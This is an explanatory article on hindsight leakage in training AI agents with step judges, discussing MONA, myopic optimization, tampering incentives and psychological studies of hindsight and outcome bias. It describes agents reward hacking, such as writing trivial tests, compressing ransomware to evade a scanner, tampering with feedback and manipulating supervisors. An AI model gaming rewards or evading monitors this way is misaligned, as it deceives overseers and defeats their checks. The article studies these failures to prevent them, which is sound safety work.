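# Hindsight leakage: what happens when the judge of an agent's steps sees their results

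## Step judges and why some reward schemes hide results from them

Hindsight leakage is a fault in the training of AI agents in which the result of an action influences a rating that was meant to ignore it. An agent is a program, usually a language model with access to tools, that works through a task one action at a time, issuing a command and reading the output before issuing the next. Developers often improve agents by reinforcement learning (RL), which uses a numerical reward to make some actions more likely and others less. Some RL methods reward an action for how good it looks before anyone knows its result. Their designers leave the result out so that the agent does not learn to do whatever happens to score well later. If the person or model rating the action sees the result anyway, the result may influence the rating, and the agent may then be trained on the information the designers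 meant to exclude.

There is also a serious case for showing judges the results, because a judge who knows what an action led to has more information and may well rate it more accurately. Weighing the two approaches requires some terminology and an understanding of why anyone would hide results from a judge.

### What a step judge does

RL researchers divide an agent's work into episodes, each one attempt at a task. At step t, the environment (a computer, a website, a simulated kitchen) is in state sₜ and the agent takes an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state and returns an observation oₜ₊₁, such as the output of a command, which the agent uses to choose its next action. The last step is step n. An action's history is everything the agent saw and did before it, and the trajectory is the record of the entire episode.

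The simplest reward checks at the end whether the task succeeded. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* that such outcome rewards give every action in a trajectory the same credit, including the ones that achieved nothing. A step judge, which can be a person or a language model, rates each action separately. In their experiments, the judge is a model that answers a yes-or-no question about each action, such as whether it helped to achieve the goal, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Trainers can give the agent these scores as reward, or researchers can use them only to evaluate an existing agent.

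A judge makes a foresight rating from the history and the action alone, and a hindsight rating after seeing some or all of what followed.

### Counting later rewards, or ignoring them

Say that each action earns a reward rₜ. Ordinary RL does not simply look for the action with the highest rₜ. It credits an action with the rewards that come after it as well, so the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, on average, is

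rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗ rₙ

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 a reward at the very end counts as much as one now. This is how RL agents learn to make sacrifices and prepare the ground: an action that earns nothing today can still come out ahead if it opens the way to a large reward later.

Myopic training drops everything after the first term and maximises

rₜ

alone, which is the same as setting γ to 0. The short sight belongs to the training, and the trained agent may still behave in a far-sighted way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, the Google DeepMind paper behind much of this debate, compare the case with language models, which learn to predict one fragment of text at a time and nevertheless write coherent paragraphs. A trainer can also settle somewhere in between, counting the rewards of the next few steps and none beyond them.

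Suppose an agent first writes the tests for a program and then writes the program, and its second reward depends on how many of its own tests the program passes. Thorough tests earn 0.5 from a step judge, and the program that follows earns another 0.5. Weak tests earn only 0.4, but almost any program passes them, so the second reward is 1. With γ = 1, ordinary RL adjusts the first step using the total reward, which is 1.0 for thorough tests and 1.4 for weak ones, so it pushes the agent towards weak tests. Myopic training adjusts the first step using only that step's reward, which is 0.5 for thorough tests and 0.4 for weak ones, so it pushes the agent towards thorough tests.

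### Multi-step reward hacking

The agent's use of feeble tests is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. A chatbot can do this in a single step by telling users what they already believe, because users rate agreement highly. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish this from multi-step reward hacking, where an undesired strategy runs over several steps and at least two of them are necessary together but insufficient on their own. The agent's hack is multi-step because the feeble tests earn little by themselves and a sloppy program would fail a thorough set of tests.

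A reviewer who checks the pair one step at a time may find nothing wrong with the first, since the feeble tests can all be correct. Such strategies are also hard to catch because sequences of actions vastly outnumber single actions, and because an early step can damage the tools used to judge later ones. Farquhar and colleagues give most weight to another reason, which is that RL can find strategies no human understands. Their example is the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Such a surprise is harmless in Go because the rules settle who has won. Where the reward is only a rough stand-in for what people want, overseers cannot count on being able to tell whether a baffling strategy is a discovery or has led to a situation in which the reward measures the wrong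 thing.

Developers today usually change the reward after someone notices bad behaviour, so behaviour that nobody notices goes uncorrected. Changing the reward can also backfire, because an agent that loses reward whenever a detector goes off may learn to avoid the detector instead of the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to make money with a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A scanner of outgoing code catches it at first. If developers then train the agent against the scanner with ordinary RL, it may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it.

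This depends on what counts as one step. In the MONA paper, a step ends when the environment gives a reward or a response that the agent could react to, and the designer has some freedom to decide how much the agent may do before then. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. If a step were very large, the same problem would recur within it.

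### The MONA objective and its rule

Myopic training on its own has an obvious drawback. If nothing later counts, the agent has no incentive to do preparatory work, and most useful tasks consist largely of preparatory work. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, repairs this by changing the reward and leaving the short horizon alone. For each action, training maximises

rₜᴵ + rₜᴬ

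and nothing else. The first term is the instantaneous reward, whatever the action earns on the spot. The second is the approval: an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans this way, but the foresight in them comes from the overseer, and a preparatory step earns reward only if the overseer can see the point of it. In the ransomware case, compressing the code would earn nothing extra. It makes the action look no more useful in advance, and this holds even if the overseer has never given a thought to compression.

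For this to work, Farquhar and colleagues write, the approval "should not depend on direct observations of the consequences of the agent's action". Almost any other way of producing it is allowed. The overseer may be a person giving scores, a hand-written function or another AI model. They may run a prediction market or commission a research project, since training can happen offline and the approval need not arrive in real time. The agent may even argue for its action beforehand, although this gives it more room to talk the overseer into approving a bad one.

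The invented numbers from the testing example show why. If the judge looks ahead, sees that the program passed all its tests, and raises its rating of the weak tests from 0.4 to 0.6, myopic training will prefer weak tests to thorough ones, even though the formula hasn't changed. The later reward now influences the first step through the judge's rating. The MONA paper left open how much the approval can depend on outcomes before the benefit disappears, and a follow-up by Heath (2026), *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, starts from that question.

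Myopic training is easily confused with process supervision, which OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) defines as rewarding each correct step of reasoning instead of only the correct final answer. Process supervision concerns what the judge rates, while myopia concerns how far back through the episode a reward is passed, so a developer can choose either without the other. Farquhar and colleagues argue that if developers rate every step but still pass rewards backwards in the ordinary way, the agent learns a process that both looks good and brings a high final reward, which can still include undetected hacks. A developer can also train strictly myopically on step ratings from a judge who has read the whole episode. Hindsight leakage occurs in this second setup, and inspecting only the training algorithm would not reveal it.

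### Where the idea came from, and what it may cost

The idea predates its name. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which pick the action that an overseer would rate most highly after long thought, whether or not it would bring the best results. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) contrasts two ways of building an AI adviser for business decisions. One optimises for decisions that look good in hindsight, measured by returns, while the other imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who evaluates them thoroughly with the help of AI tools.

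*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (Byrnes, 2023) describes a more exact version, which Byrnes got from the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky, who in turn credited mainly Christiano. The AI thinks for a while without access to the outside world and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. Occasionally, the auditors pause everything and rate the proposal without carrying it out. The resulting update applies only to what the AI did since its previous step. Byrnes compares the AI to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will be waiting at the gates of heaven to judge whether sending it would have been right. The email's consequences affect that judgment only as far as the boss can foresee them. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues presented an algorithm based on the idea, along with experiments, and Byrnes later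 added a note to the essay saying that the idea is now also called MONA.

Byrnes accepted that the scheme solves the narrow problem of accidentally rewarding harmful behaviour, but doubted that a powerful AI trained this way could get much done. Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier about the tempering temperature of its steel. The question may be excellent, but an auditor who has not worked on the project can hardly tell it from a thousand similar questions that would not help. Because the AI's reward comes only from the audit, the auditor would have to be able to pick out the useful one. Byrnes thought the loss of capability could be very large, perhaps prohibitive, but warned that this judgement rested on a particular picture of future AI and might not apply to language models. This possible loss remains the best reason for wanting to let the judge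 see results, since an auditor could judge much better from the supplier's reply whether the question was worth asking.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that a MONA agent will not learn strategies its overseers cannot follow, whether harmful or excellent, and they doubt that it would find anything like AlphaGo's move. MONA also does not help against single-step hacking, so an action that merely looks good to the judge is still rewarded. They do not recommend it for systems available when they wrote, which they thought had limited potential for harm, and would first step up monitoring and the detection of reward hacking. They allow exceptions where a developer cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and does not trust monitoring to catch them all. They mainly wanted the method to be understood before much more capable systems need it.

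### Three views of the same action

The window k measures how much a judge sees. It is the number of environment responses after the action that the judge gets to read. Three settings are common.

| View | What the judge sees | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | The history and the action | k = 0 |
| Immediate result | The same, plus the environment's first response | k = 1 |
| Full trajectory | The whole episode | every remaining response |

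Liu and colleagues compare these views, among others, in a simulated household where the agent acts by typing commands. In one episode, the task is to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent puts the mug away cold, takes it out again, carries it to the microwave, opens the door, heats the mug and returns it to the cabinet. To judge the step that opens the microwave, a judge with only the prefix has to infer that the mug still needs heating and that opening the door is a step towards it. The immediate result adds only that the door is now open. A judge with the full trajectory also sees the agent heat the mug and put it in the cabinet. The researchers remove any label that states whether the task succeeded, but a judge that sees the whole episode can often guess.

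In this case the wider view helps the judge understand what the action was for. In a variant, the agent does not know where the mug is and opens the nearest of several identical cabinets. In one episode the mug is inside, and in another the cabinet is empty. The history and the action are the same in both, so a foresight rating should be too. A judge who sees the result may well rate the action higher when the mug is there, and that difference is hindsight leakage. This can happen without the full trajectory, because the first response after the action already shows whether the mug was there.

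Most real steps mix the two cases. A judge who watches the mug heat up learns both that opening the door was necessary and that it worked. Under MONA's rule, the judge can't use even the first, more useful fact, because it came from looking at the consequences. Under other schemes, a trainer might want the judge to use it. We therefore need to find out how much better the judge understands the action as the window grows from k = 0, how much the rating merely follows the result, and what an agent learns from the mixture.

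## Theory: how a visible result changes what the agent is rewarded for

During training, an agent receives only a score for each action, not the judge's reasons for it. Over many episodes, training makes the actions with the highest average scores more common. To work out how a visible result affects the agent, we only need to examine what goes into that average.

### The rating as an average over results

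Write hₜ for the history at step t. A judge who sees only the prefix gives a rating J(hₜ, aₜ). A judge with a window of k also reads the next k responses, so the rating becomes J(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ). Myopic training still uses this one number and ignores every later reward. But the same action in the same situation can draw different responses in different episodes, so training maximises the average

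E[ J(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ) | hₜ, aₜ ]

over the responses that tend to follow that action. An agent can raise this average by choosing an action that the judge likes in itself. It can also raise it by choosing an action that makes well-rated responses more likely, and this route exists only because the judge looks at the responses.

The case of k = 1 comes from research on a different problem. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied agents that can tamper with their own feedback, for instance by pressing a button that adds points to their score. In their model, a supervisor's honest approval of action a in state s is δ(s, a), and the state that follows the action adds a number c(sₜ₊₁) to it before the agent receives it. Myopic training then favours the action with the highest

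δ(sₜ, a) + E[ c(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, a ]

The algebra is the same whether c comes from a button or from a judge who scores a step higher after seeing the next screen. Uesato and colleagues also proved that this extra term can reverse the ranking that approval gives to two actions. Suppose the less approved action is more likely to lead to a particular next state, by a difference in probability of D. If the bonus at that state is larger than the gap in approval divided by D, the less approved action has the higher expected reward.

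### Thorough tests against trivial ones

Take again the agent that first writes the tests for a program and then the program itself, this time with new numbers. Thorough tests have a foresight rating of 0.8 and trivial tests 0.4. The agent's later code passes the thorough tests half the time and the trivial ones always. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose the judge puts weight w on the result and 1 − w on the foresight rating. The average ratings are then

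thorough: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

trivial: 0.4(1 − w) + w = 0.4 + 0.6w

and the order flips at w = 4/9, or about 0.44. At w = 0.5 the thorough tests average 0.65 and the trivial ones 0.70, so the agent learns to write trivial tests, although half of each rating still reflects what the judge would have thought in advance. The bound from Uesato and colleagues gives the same threshold. The gap in approval is 0.4 and the difference in pass rate is 0.5, so a pass has to count 0.8 times as much as the foresight rating, which is the ratio of 4/9 to 5/9.

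With a weaker leak, at w = 0.2, the thorough tests still score higher, but by 0.22 instead of 0.4, so the agent still learns to write them, though from a weaker signal. The value of w at which trivial tests overtake thorough ones depends on the gap between their foresight ratings. If the thorough tests had a foresight rating of only 0.5, trivial tests would overtake them at w = 1/6. Most choices in a long task are between actions that look about equally sensible, so even a judge who is only slightly swayed by results can determine which one is rewarded more.

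The threshold also depends on how good the agent is at the later step. Suppose the tests stay the same but the agent's code improves until it passes the thorough ones nine times out of ten. The average score for thorough tests becomes 0.8 + 0.1w, and trivial tests now don't score higher until w reaches 0.8.

### What the second response adds

The first response after an action, oₜ₊₁, comes from the environment alone. The agent has acted, and a website, a compiler or another person has answered. To get to oₜ₊₂, the agent has to act again:

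aₜ → oₜ₊₁ → aₜ₊₁ → oₜ₊₂

With k = 1, the average rating of an action therefore depends on the action and how the environment works, while with k = 2 or more it also depends on the agent's later behaviour. In the testing example, the first response might be just a notice that the test file is saved. The judge can only learn whether the code passes from the second response, which comes after the agent has written the code.

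Multi-step reward hacking can therefore increase the agent's reward again once k reaches 2. Trivial tests earn little reward unless the agent later exploits them, which a judge with k = 1 never sees. With k = 2, exploiting the tests one step later raises the agent's reward for writing them.

What the agent is rewarded for also changes during training. As training changes how the agent writes code, the average rating of the tests changes too. That changes the tests, and therefore the code the agent has to write. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar entanglement in a variant of MONA that counts the rewards of the next few steps. They found its effects hard to predict, though probably more benign than those of optimising the later rewards directly.

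### The missing arrow

Farquhar and colleagues argue for MONA using a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. They ask which parts of the diagram an agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over X if it could get more reward by controlling X directly. Under a criterion that the AI researcher Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2021, a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action through X to a reward that counts for that action.

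Their Theorem 3.1 compares the two kinds of training. When a MONA agent takes action aₜ, it has a control incentive over the state the action leads to, sₜ₊₁, and over the two parts of its own reward, rₜᴵ and rₜᴬ. It has none over any later state or reward. An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over all of them. (The paper writes the resulting state as sᵢ for an action aᵢ. Elsewhere in the paper the same symbol stands for the state in which the agent acts, but the chains in the proof run from aᵢ to sᵢ to the rewards, so there it has to be the state that follows.)

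The proof takes a few lines. Under ordinary RL, the chain

aₜ → sₜ₊₁ → sₜ₊₂ → … → sₙ → rₙ

ends in a reward that counts for aₜ, so the agent has a reason to control every state along it. A MONA agent acts in the same world and influences the same later states. But the later rewards do not count for aₜ, and no arrow leads from the later states back to the rewards that do.

When the judge's window widens to k = 2, its approval of aₜ depends on sₜ₊₂. This creates the chain aₜ → sₜ₊₁ → sₜ₊₂ → rₜᴬ, which gives the agent an incentive to control sₜ₊₂. If the judge reads the full trajectory, its approval of each action depends on every later state, so the agent has an incentive to control all the states that an ordinary RL agent would have an incentive to control.

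The diagram has the same arrows for a judge with w = 0.01 as for one with w = 0.9, so the theorem can show where an incentive is possible but not whether it is strong enough to matter. The agent also still has an incentive to talk the judge into approving, whatever the window.

### Luck averages out

Most of the unfairness of judging decisions by their results averages out in training. The usual objection is that a good decision can turn out badly. For example, at w = 0.5, an agent that writes thorough tests is rated 0.9 when its code happens to pass and 0.4 when it happens to fail. Neither is a fair rating of the tests, but training responds to their average, 0.65.

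The same goes for the household agent that looks for a mug among identical cabinets. If the mug is equally likely to be in any of them, hindsight raises the rating of every choice by the same amount on average, so it does not change which choice is rewarded most on average. The ratings become noisier, so training may take longer, but the agent learns nothing false about the cabinets.

The part of the result that depends on the action remains after averaging. In the testing example, the judge adds w times the pass rate that each kind of test leads to. Ordinary RL would use that same pass rate, which is the action's average effect on the measured outcome, to credit the tests with the later reward. Training with a judge at w = 0.3 is in effect 70% foresight and 30% ordinary RL.

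Whether that is good or bad depends on the measurement. Suppose the judge saw how the code did on a separate set of high-quality tests that the agent had no part in writing. Writing thorough tests of its own would probably help the agent write code that passes the separate ones, so the leak would reinforce the right choice. The problem in the example is that the judge measures success by tests the agent wrote.

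An experiment in which a judge reacts to results determined purely by chance shows that the judge gives results some weight, but does not by itself demonstrate a bad incentive. A judge often cannot tell whether a success came from luck or from the agent's manoeuvring, so it is likely to give the result the same weight in both cases.

### A rational judge leaks too

All of this can happen even when the judge reasons well. If a developer asks the judge how valuable an action was, meaning how likely it was to lead to success, the result is evidence about that, and ignoring it would discard information.

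Showing the judge the result does no harm on average if the judge's forecasts are accurate. Suppose the judge gives an action a 30% chance of success, and it does succeed 30% of the time. A judge that sees the result will give a rating of 1 in 30% of episodes and 0 in the rest, which also averages 0.3. The average changes only where the forecast was wrong. If the agent has found a trick that makes the action succeed 90% of the time, and the judge doesn't know about it, the foresight rating stays at 0.3 while the hindsight ratings average 0.9.

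For a rational judge, then, seeing the result adds, on average, credit for success the judge didn't foresee and blame for failure it didn't foresee. MONA is meant to keep this credit and blame out of the reward, but someone who wants the strongest possible agent would want this information most.

If the developer instead asks how good the decision was given the information available at the time, the result is irrelevant, and a perfectly rational judge would give the same answer with or without it. Any shift is then a mistake that experimenters can measure. When the question is about an action's value or helpfulness, a shift is not necessarily a mistake. Liu and colleagues found that judges who read the whole episode score actions very differently depending on whether they answer "did this action help?" or "will the task succeed?", but the result is relevant to both questions.

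Real judges complicate this because they overlook things. A judge who missed a typo in a command will learn about it from the error message. Lowering the rating is then a correction, even if the step is judged only on what could have been known beforehand, because the typo was already there to see. But it also makes the rating depend on the result, so a developer who wants such corrections has to accept some hindsight leakage.

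### The supervisor who assigns the credit

The idea that a judge's hindsight could undo myopic training came up well before MONA, in an argument over whether such training was worth doing. In 2020 Richard Ngo, a coauthor of Uesato's on the tampering paper, argued that it was not. Predicting an action's consequences is much harder for a supervisor than waiting to see them, and Ngo could find no clear safety benefit to justify the extra difficulty.

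Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, replied that the supervisor could still consider consequences by collecting a full trajectory, looking at how things turned out, and then rating each action separately.

Ngo answered that this would remove the main reason for using myopic training. Suppose an agent's first n actions together manipulate the supervisor into thinking that the resulting state is wonderful. A supervisor who reads the whole trajectory will rate all n actions more highly, and training will reinforce them. Ordinary RL would do the same by giving the last action a high reward and passing it back to the earlier ones. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result is called credit assignment, and hindsight credit assignment methods deliberately use later results to do it better. In Shah's proposal, the supervisor assigns credit across time instead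 of the training algorithm, so the agent has the same reason to manipulate.

Shah agreed that a supervisor worried about manipulation over N actions should not let the agent take N actions before rating them. But Shah thought the main benefit of approval was that people are better at rating actions than at specifying rewards. In a well-known failure, an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles instead of finishing the race, because circling scored well. A person rating its actions would have disapproved of the circling, with or without hindsight. This benefit doesn't depend on how long the supervisor waits before rating, so a scheme whose ratings are influenced by results may still be safer than one with a crude automatic reward.

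Ngo later called Shah's hybrid "semi-myopia" and accepted that it would be cheaper than strict myopia, at the price of being more open to manipulation. Ngo also showed that the word "myopic" settles very little. Take any approval function M(s, a). Ordinary RL will learn the same best behaviour from the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. What matters is therefore where the approval comes from.

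Ngo also made the more radical claim that hiding the results would not help much. An agent might write a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plan to include propaganda for AI. To rate the first paragraph properly, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the supervisor in effect reads the propaganda and is persuaded by it. Ngo argued that a prediction too vague to have this effect would also be too vague to train an agent for demanding work. To oversee the design of a rocket, for example, a supervisor has to know months in advance which nuts and bolts the rocket will need.

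Shah and Ngo disagreed about whether a forecast can be good enough to guide useful work but too coarse to reproduce the manipulation. Shah hoped it could, partly because the supervisor could be a person helped by AI systems and so more capable than the agent. Ngo thought it unlikely. Even if Ngo is right, seeing the real trajectory makes matters worse wherever the supervisor's predictions are incomplete, because the supervisor then reads propaganda that nobody could have predicted.

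### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues treat dependence on outcomes as a matter of degree and list six ways to produce the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

At the safe end, overseers imagine finishing the task themselves and approve an action if it would help them do so. The agent gains nothing by preparing a plan that the overseer would never carry out. But the overseer must be able to do the whole task, which Farquhar and colleagues consider too restrictive in most cases.

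Evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with one, so the overseer can instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right approach in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

The overseer can also hand the prediction to someone better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. This can go wrong even before anyone has seen a result. In one of the MONA experiments, an agent rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicts the correct decision, which gives the agent a reason to hint at it in the text. Traders might spot the hint and bid on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the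 rewritten text without knowing why the traders expected it to do well. Hiding results is therefore not enough on its own, because a forecaster with money on the measured reward can supply in advance the same signal that a judge would get from hindsight.

The next option is for the overseer to complete the task after the agent's action, in a realistic simulator or in the real environment, and to base the approval on the resulting reward. The agent can no longer rely on its own later actions, because someone else takes the remaining steps. But it can still nudge them into finishing a hack without realising it. Farquhar and colleagues' agent learned to do this when a frozen model made the loan decisions.

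If the agent itself completes the task in the simulator, most of the protection is lost, because a perfect simulator gives the agent much the same incentives as ordinary RL. If the simulator is imperfect, the agent at least has no reason to exploit real-world features that the simulator lacks.

In the extreme case, the overseer lets the real episode play out and computes the approval from the final reward. MONA is then equivalent to ordinary RL and has no benefit.

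A judge who rates each step after reading the full trajectory falls somewhere between the overseer who predicts and ordinary RL, depending on w, the weight the result gets in the rating. With w = 0 the judge predicts as the overseer does, and with w = 1 the scheme is ordinary RL. The developer may not know w, and it may differ between kinds of action, so it is hard to say how close such a scheme is to either case.

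No one has established that safety falls steadily along the list. Farquhar and colleagues left that question to others. Heath began the work in a small grid world but did not test the two designs in which someone plays out the rest of the task in a simulator, and named them as the next step.

### Letting the overseer see one response

After the MONA paper appeared, Shah recommended that, when the method is applied to an agent that uses a computer, the overseer be shown the literal immediate consequence of each action, which is k = 1. Shah thought this seemed safe and would prevent a lot of silly errors. For example, an agent booking a restaurant table might click on a link to the menu, and an inattentive overseer might approve. If the next screen were shown too, the overseer would see a list of dishes and no booking form. Shah did not think showing the result was essential. Without it, the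 agent might be somewhat inefficient, but by the next step the overseer would see the menu in the history and approve of going back.

The recommendation is looser than the paper's written rule against observing consequences, but it is compatible with Theorem 3.1. The diagram behind the theorem already has an arrow from the state that follows the action to the approval, so a judge with k = 1 adds no new arrow. The agent has an incentive to control that state but no later ones.

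Another result in the paper suggests why seeing a single response may be fairly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent will behave optimally, as measured by the reward, if the approval equals the expected value of the next state, which is the average future reward from wherever the action leads. An overseer could work this out in advance, but would need to know how the environment will respond. Alternatively, the overseer could look at the state that actually came up and estimate its value. Over many episodes the two methods give the same average, provided the overseer would have predicted the responses correctly. So at k = 1, the overseer learns how the website works from its response, but still has to predict everything that comes afterwards.

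The agent gains a reason to make the next screen look good. It could run a command that only prints a success message. An attentive judge may catch this, since it also sees the command, and MONA was never a defence against single-step hacks. A hack that takes two of the agent's steps still earns nothing extra for the first, because the payoff comes after the last thing the judge sees when scoring that step.

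Uesato and colleagues saw this behavior in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks recorded the agents' feedback, so an agent could change its score by moving a block. Agents trained with ordinary RL tampered in 78% of episodes, while agents trained myopically on approval did so in 18% or 26%, depending on the learning algorithm. The myopic agents threw blocks they came across on the way to the apples but did not go looking for them. Myopia therefore protects less against tampering when the agent's normal route offers more chances to tamper.

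It also depends on how much one response can contain. The window is measured in responses, and a response may take a second or a week to arrive. If the agent writes its tests, its code and a script to run them as three steps, a judge with k = 1 can't tell from the first step's response whether the code passes. If it does all three in one command, the first response contains the final score, and the rating of that command can depend on the outcome of the whole project. The same happens when an agent starts an overnight training run, or delegates a task to another agent and gets back a finished report.

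Uesato and colleagues expected real applications to use such high-level actions because people find them easier to rate, but warned that a single one could start a long series of smaller actions that ends in tampering. Shah also advised against rating individual clicks and suggested letting the agent take perhaps a hundred in each step. But the immediate consequence of a step is then the consequence of a hundred clicks. Shah's two pieces of advice therefore conflict, because showing the first response becomes less safe as steps get larger. A developer who wants to follow both could let the overseer see that a long process has started but withhold its final result.

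### Rating an action that nobody took

Uesato and colleagues proposed a remedy called decoupled approval, which separates the action taken from the action judged instead of hiding the result. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for feedback on the other, and training uses that feedback to adjust only the action it asked about. The state that follows may still distort the feedback, but the action under review did not cause that state, so the distortion favours no action over any other and cancels out on average. In the apple-collecting world, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% of episodes to 12% with one algorithm and from 18% to 6% with the other. An agent that learned from true rewards it could not alter also had a rate of 6%.

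Decoupling would probably do less against hindsight leakage. The proof assumes that a given state raises or lowers the feedback by the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. That holds if a good result makes the judge more generous toward every action. But a judge who has just seen trivial tests lead to a perfect score may rate trivial tests in particular more highly, and then the distortion no longer cancels out. Decoupling also makes the judge's task harder, because the judge has to imagine the results of an action the agent didn't take. This would remove most of the accuracy that showing the judge results was meant to add.

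## Experiments on people who know how a decision turned out

How much a visible result distorts training depends on the weight the judge gives it, which can't be derived from theory. Psychologists have measured something close to this weight in people since the 1970s, and they distinguish two effects. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know what happened to overestimate how predictable it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the rater knows everything the decider knew. A step judge could show either. After reading an error message, it might judge that the agent should have expected the error, or it might judge that nobody could have expected it and lower the rating anyway.

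### Outcomes look more predictable afterwards

The founding experiment on hindsight bias used accounts of obscure events. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel about 150 words on an event such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account stopped before the end of the war and listed four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of them as the true outcome. Each of these four groups read about a different outcome, so three of the four sentences were false.

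Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. In all 24, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than people who had read no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was largest when the outcome had looked unlikely beforehand.

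Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for those who had read no ending and 4.11 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

Fischhoff conceded that some of this rise might be justified, because news of a Gurkha victory could teach a reader something real, such as how badly the British suffered from the climate. In a second experiment, he gave 80 students the endings and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Lessons from the ending could not justify a higher estimate under that instruction, but the students' estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who didn't know it. This was not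 statistically different from the original 10.8 points. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had seen no ending, and knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

The second experiment is the most relevant to hindsight leakage, because the obvious instruction to give a judge who has seen the result is to rate the step as if they didn't know it.

### How large the effect is

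Fischhoff's paper prompted hundreds of others. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. They estimated that the bias might change nobody's decisions, and would change those of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome people learned about. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 252 effects from 95 studies and found a mean difference of 0.39 standard deviations.

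The two estimates nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations between groups of equal size. With an effect of 0.39, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it would. Both reviews found especially large effects for almanac questions, which ask for general-knowledge facts. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are more like what a step judge reads.

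Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an effect of 0.12 across all their comparisons combined. (Their printed confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is so lopsided around 0.12 that it may contain a misprint.) The Brazilian study is hard to dismiss because the researchers preregistered it, meaning that they recorded their plan before collecting data. It does not outweigh the pooled evidence, but the size of the effect clearly can't be taken for granted in a new setting.

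The direction of the effect can depend on what people are asked. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew what had happened, but misremembered their own earlier predictions as closer to the outcome than they had been.

### Good decisions with bad results

A judge who thinks a failure was predictable will think worse of the decision that led to it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether the result also affects the rating directly by telling participants the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other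 the man dies.

Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 medical cases and rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Some cases were matched versions that differed in outcome, and these were placed far apart. In one pair, the physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs, the students rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when they succeeded. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the results probably understate the effect.

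In a medical case, a participant may suspect that the physician knew more than the case described. Baron and Hershey therefore also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take a certain $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the choice to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although he received $200 either way.

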